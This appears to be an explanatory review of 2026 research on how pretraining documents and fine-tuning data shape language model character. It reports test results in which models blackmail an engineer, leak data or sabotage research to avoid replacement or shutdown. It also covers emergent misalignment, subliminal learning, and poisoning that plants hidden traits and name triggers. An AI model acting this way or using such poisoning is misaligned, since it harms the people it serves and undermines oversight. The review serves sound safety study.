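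The studies differ on how much the documents' content matters beyond those questions. In OpenAI's conversation tests, the models trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same. In agent tests, such as impossible coding tasks that check whether a model cheats, the average scores of all three models were statistically indistinguishable. Tice and colleagues ran no agent tests and did not train their models to reason, so their results do not contradict that finding. The amount of text is unlikely to fully explain the difference between the studies, since Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from about 500 million tokens added late in training.

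### Same fine-tuning, different values

Documents may influence a model more when later training builds on them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a model spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of that behavior.

The simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents explained the preferences as a liking for affordable things, and another explained them as a liking for American things. Each of two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on one set, then fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences alone. The copy trained on the affordability documents went on to favor cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural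 questions. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with both values, and the earlier documents determined which one the model learned.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a test of agentic misalignment, in which a model harms people or breaks rules to protect itself or its goals. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking company data. Training on spec documents before fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, this second approach did about as well as the first on Qwen3-32B.

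Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these results. This may help explain OpenAI's weak results, because its models were given no examples of aligned behavior after training on the documents.

The same process can produce behavior that nobody intended. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone produced neither trait. After further fine-tuning only to explain science like a rubber duck, the models also began urging users to give up friendships. Across three characters and two models, the trait left out of fine-tuning appeared in 23% to 93% of replies to questions designed to bring it out. It stayed at 0% in models that had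 not been trained on the documents, and at 10% or less when fine-tuning taught a similar but different trait.

These links could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of its replies to questions about whisky. No document mentioned both the style and whisky, so a search for a document connecting them would find nothing. A safety test run before the fine-tuning would also have missed the problem.

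### Blackmail in tests of Claude

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic reduced this behavior and where they think it came from.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

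A much smaller set of different conversations, totaling 3 million tokens, worked equally well. In each, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each one to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants the model to have, and without that revision the rate was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although they did not target blackmail.

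Training on scenarios close to the test generalized poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on the documents also had limits, since models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail: Anthropic's training in good behavior might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other skills might have generalized badly, or safety training might have left a gap. They favor the third. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. In the blackmail scenario, the model may therefore have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had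 learned in pretraining about how an AI would behave.

Several results fit this account. In a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were no longer playing the character that safety training had shaped. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct without any change to the later fine-tuning. Further reinforcement learning also reduced misconduct, which is evidence against the idea that earlier training had accidentally rewarded it. But the further training used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training for other skills had contributed.

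The evidence is weaker on where the model's expectations came from. Kutasov and colleagues write that it "most likely" learned them from science fiction. That is plausible, especially since science fiction also ranked highest in the influence scores for an assistant's refusal to be shut down. But adding good stories can improve behavior whether or not bad stories caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by removing the science fiction, repeating the pretraining and checking whether blackmail became rarer. Tice and colleagues came closest to such a test with their filtered model, but it was far smaller than Claude, its filter also removed nonfiction about AI, and it only chose between two written options.

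## Emergent misalignment: which fine-tuning examples change a model's character

Fine-tuning can also give a model a bad character by accident. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), the training led a model to advocate enslaving humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code.

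The usual test asks the model eight open-ended questions, many times each. One is about what it would do as ruler of the world, and in another the user only mentions being bored. A second language model scores every reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. Critics have called the test unrealistic and sensitive to the thresholds chosen. In one study with the same setup, though, the scoring model's classifications matched those of two human annotators 91% and 93% of the time.

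Fine-tuning on bad advice can cause emergent misalignment, just as fine-tuning on bad code can. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' replies to the test questions were misaligned. The rate never exceeded 0.5% after training on good answers in the same fields, so the misalignment came from the harmful content of the answers, not from fine-tuning itself or the subject matter.

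Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the training prompts explained that the insecure code was for teaching. Models trained this way did not become broadly misaligned, as *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) notes. The flaws alone therefore can't explain the effect. It seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it, since supplying flawed code to a teacher who asked for it is not a sign of ill will.

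### A character the model already knew

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a character that the model learned to represent in pretraining. A model could fit the bad medical answers by learning a long list of medical errors, or by becoming more like a character who gives bad advice. The persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah would predict the second change, which also affects replies on other subjects.

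The same pattern occurs in a harmless case. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 now-obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model took on a 19th-century persona, even on other subjects.

The models' internal activity provides more direct evidence. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable kind of text. Using one, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o and showed that strengthening or weakening it changed how misaligned the model was. Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on their four models. Compared with training on good advice, training on bad advice raised the activity of features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to talk an assistant out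 of its rules, and lowered the activity of features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity.

They then added one feature at a time to the internal activity of models trained on good advice. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a feature that is active on requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant made 62% of replies misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Subtracting a different feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B reduced their misalignment rate to about 1%. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

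These tests show that features present before the harmful fine-tuning can produce the behavior, but not that fine-tuning works only through them. Only 20% of the hand-selected features caused misalignment, and the features that had shifted most were no more likely to do so. Most of the features that shifted had no obvious connection with alignment.

Paulo and colleagues cite two findings by Soligo and colleagues that may explain why training changes the model's whole character when it only needs to change the medical answers. A single rank-one adapter, the smallest kind of change to a weight matrix, is enough to produce the broad behavior. Training can also keep the harm narrow, but this took an added penalty for changing the model's outputs. Without such a penalty, training tends to arrive at the broad solution, which suggests that it is easier to learn.

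The persona need not be a machine. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931, which excludes HAL 9000 and modern writing about the risks of advanced AI. If Talkie showed emergent misalignment, it could not depend on such text, and a general idea of a bad character would be enough. The test would not completely rule out the influence of stories about dangerous machines, because Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers wipe out humanity, dates from 1920.

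### Villains on the web

If the persona comes from pretraining, the models must have learned it from some of the pretraining text. The developers of the four models have not published their data, so Vetter and colleagues instead searched one million web documents from the open corpus used to train OLMo 3. They ranked the documents by how strongly each activated 23 features that had caused misalignment. Documents near the top included descriptions of fictional villains from fan sites, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse and opinionated blog posts. Features connected with sarcasm activated on mocking text about almost any subject.

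The researchers then tested whether these documents could cause misalignment. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 documents, generated a user question that each document could answer, and fine-tuned models to reply with the cleaned-up document. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a run where 32% of the replies were incoherent.

The misalignment rate reached almost 11%, with 5% of replies incoherent, when a language model instead wrote new questions and answers using each document only as a starting point. The content of the documents clearly contributed. In one comparison on Gemma 3, question-and-answer pairs based on the villain documents produced a misalignment rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents. But the content alone was not enough, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of a language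 model's phrasing.

This weakens any claim to have found the source of emergent misalignment. Ranking text by activation finds what a feature responds to now, but the model may have learned that feature from other text. The failure of the human-written documents doesn't rule them out as a source either. A model may learn what villains are like from pretraining text, and fine-tuning may then attach that character to the assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest this themselves, with the synthetic answers efficiently pointing to a persona the model already has. The direct test would be to add or remove villain stories during pretraining, which was beyond their budget.

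### Ranking the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues checked attribution scores by retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and estimated how much each example influenced misaligned replies. To avoid crediting examples that only taught the model to give advice, they contrasted better and worse replies to the same question. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, repeating this 12 times for each way of choosing that fifth. They also tried WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is.

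| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores evidently contain information that harmfulness ratings don't. They were also informative in the middle of the ranking, since when the researchers divided the data into tenths by influence and trained on each one separately, the more influential tenths generally produced more misalignment. The misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher with the top tenth than with a random tenth, and about 20 points lower with the bottom tenth. Influence scores worked much better here than they did for Li, Zhao and colleagues on harmful fine-tuning data, though that test was to pick out a few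 harmful examples among harmless ones.

Even so, the ranking doesn't isolate a small set of examples responsible for the misalignment. Removing the most influential fifth leaves a model that is still misaligned 40% of the time, and a random 5% of the data is enough to match the full dataset. The scores may partly measure how much a model learns from an example. A model trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad career advice less often, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%.

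Paulo and colleagues could not say what makes an example influential. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but selecting examples for those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did. The ranking also depends on the model. Influence scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and the correlations were sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked, but less well than using OLMo's own.

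### Traits that survive filtering

Every example in these experiments was bad, but ordinary fine-tuning data mixes good and bad examples. Developers would like to improve a model by deleting the examples that show an unwanted trait. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) reports that this often works poorly. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on sample replies, which usually come from another model called the teacher. Learning from a teacher's replies is called distillation.

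The researchers studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. It sometimes would not accept that the year was 2026, it committed blackmail in a contrived test, and it expressed negative emotion when a user kept calling it wrong. They took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on replies from different teacher models. The date confusion and the blackmail persisted when the replies came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely disappeared with the dataset's original replies, which came from other companies' models.

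Replacing Gemini's replies with OLMo's on a small group of prompts removed each trait. For date confusion, the group was the 734 prompts for which either set of replies mentioned a date. For blackmail, it was the 540 prompts for which either set contained role-play. Dropping these prompts altogether had almost no effect.

The difference makes sense if the trait has many sources in the data. After deletion, the remaining replies still come from Gemini, and they may contain milder versions of the behavior or suggest the same character. Replacement gives the model examples of different behavior in the situations where the trait would appear. As with the hidden cities, this redundancy also makes attribution difficult, because no single example has much effect.

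Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed but depended little on which model had written the replies. The choice of teacher model therefore can't explain every trait that a student model inherits.

Some fine-tuning examples pass on a trait without showing it. In Koghuashvili (2026), *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, the teacher was a model that was trained to favor gambles and sometimes made up justifications for its choices. Students trained on its answers learned to rationalize breaking a rule. This happened even when the training dilemmas allowed either option, so a filter for rule violations would have removed nothing.

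The extreme case is subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait. In Anthropic's *Subliminal Learning*, a teacher model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread in the same way through data that looks benign. The effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, which suggests that the signal depends on how a particular network responds to the numbers. Google DeepMind's result probably has another cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters.

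Training on random numbers can change a model's favorite animal even without a teacher model. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models to continue lists with random numbers. For each number, they estimated whether learning to predict it would push the model toward naming a particular animal as its favorite. They then retrained the original model on the same lists, using these estimates to choose which numbers to leave out of the loss, and its favorite animal changed. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed or data order. A person could not have identified these numbers by reading the lists, because their effect depends on the network being trained.

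### When clean data makes things worse

Testing a suspicious set of examples by itself can also mislead. Clarke and colleagues studied inoculation prompts, which openly ask for bad behavior during training. Like the teaching control, these prompts are meant to make the model connect the behavior with the request and not with its own character. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples in which an assistant games the scoring of a simple task, always under a prompt that makes passing the grading script the only goal. On unrelated questions asked under that prompt, 6.7% of the model's replies were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training.

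Next, they kept the training set at 970 examples but replaced 80% of them with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, although the model had seen only a fifth as many bad examples. Under the ordinary prompt it was 4.5%. These figures come from the point in each run when misalignment under the inoculation prompt peaked.

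Their clearest demonstration uses subliminal learning. A teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on those lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. The effect disappeared when they removed the names from the training data.

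Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, a model that divides the credit for an outcome among the features that accompany it. Every German-influenced list has two such features, the number task and the name Michael. Either could account for the trait, and training favors the explanation that requires the smaller change to the model. The task fills the whole prompt and reply, while the name is one word, so training ties the trait to the task. The student then doesn't show the trait in conversation, where no one is asking for lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which rules out the task and leaves the name, which can turn up in any conversation.

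In their formula, the share of the trait that appears when a user mentions the name is

share = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to attach the trait to the task and to the name, respectively, and c is much larger than a. For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the share is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the last term in the denominator from 30 to 0.015 and raises the share to about 76%. Unrelated clean data has q = 0 and leaves the share at 3%.

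The experiments mostly agree with the prediction about similarity. When the researchers replaced the honest answers in the inoculation test with math problems, misalignment was 6.0%, no higher than with the bad examples alone. With general instructions, it was 9.7%. However, a different model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples, which contradicts the regression formula. All the language models in the study were small, and the researchers built the poisoned datasets themselves.

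The same 5,000 lists have almost no effect in one dataset and a decisive effect in another, so a score for a single example cannot be assumed to hold across datasets. An influence score accounts for the other training data through its curvature term, but only for the data used to train that model.

### Finding a hidden trait

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) offers a partial answer. It tests a method called GradDiff on datasets from earlier work on phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answers ordinary prompts. A student model trained on those answers picks up the preference, even after researchers have filtered out the obvious references to it. The test includes a clean set of answers for comparison. GradDiff identified the hidden trait without the researchers specifying what to look for.

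Removing the trait is harder. The available figures come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a summary written by a language model. It describes a related method that chose 1% of the poisoned answers and replaced them with clean versions. This reduced the share of replies mentioning the preferred subject from 63% to 31%, while replacing a random 1% left it at 61%. Replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them, as it had for Google DeepMind. But the method requires a clean version of each answer, and Rosser and colleagues reportedly call their test unrealistically favorable and warn that the methods would be difficult to apply to the largest models.
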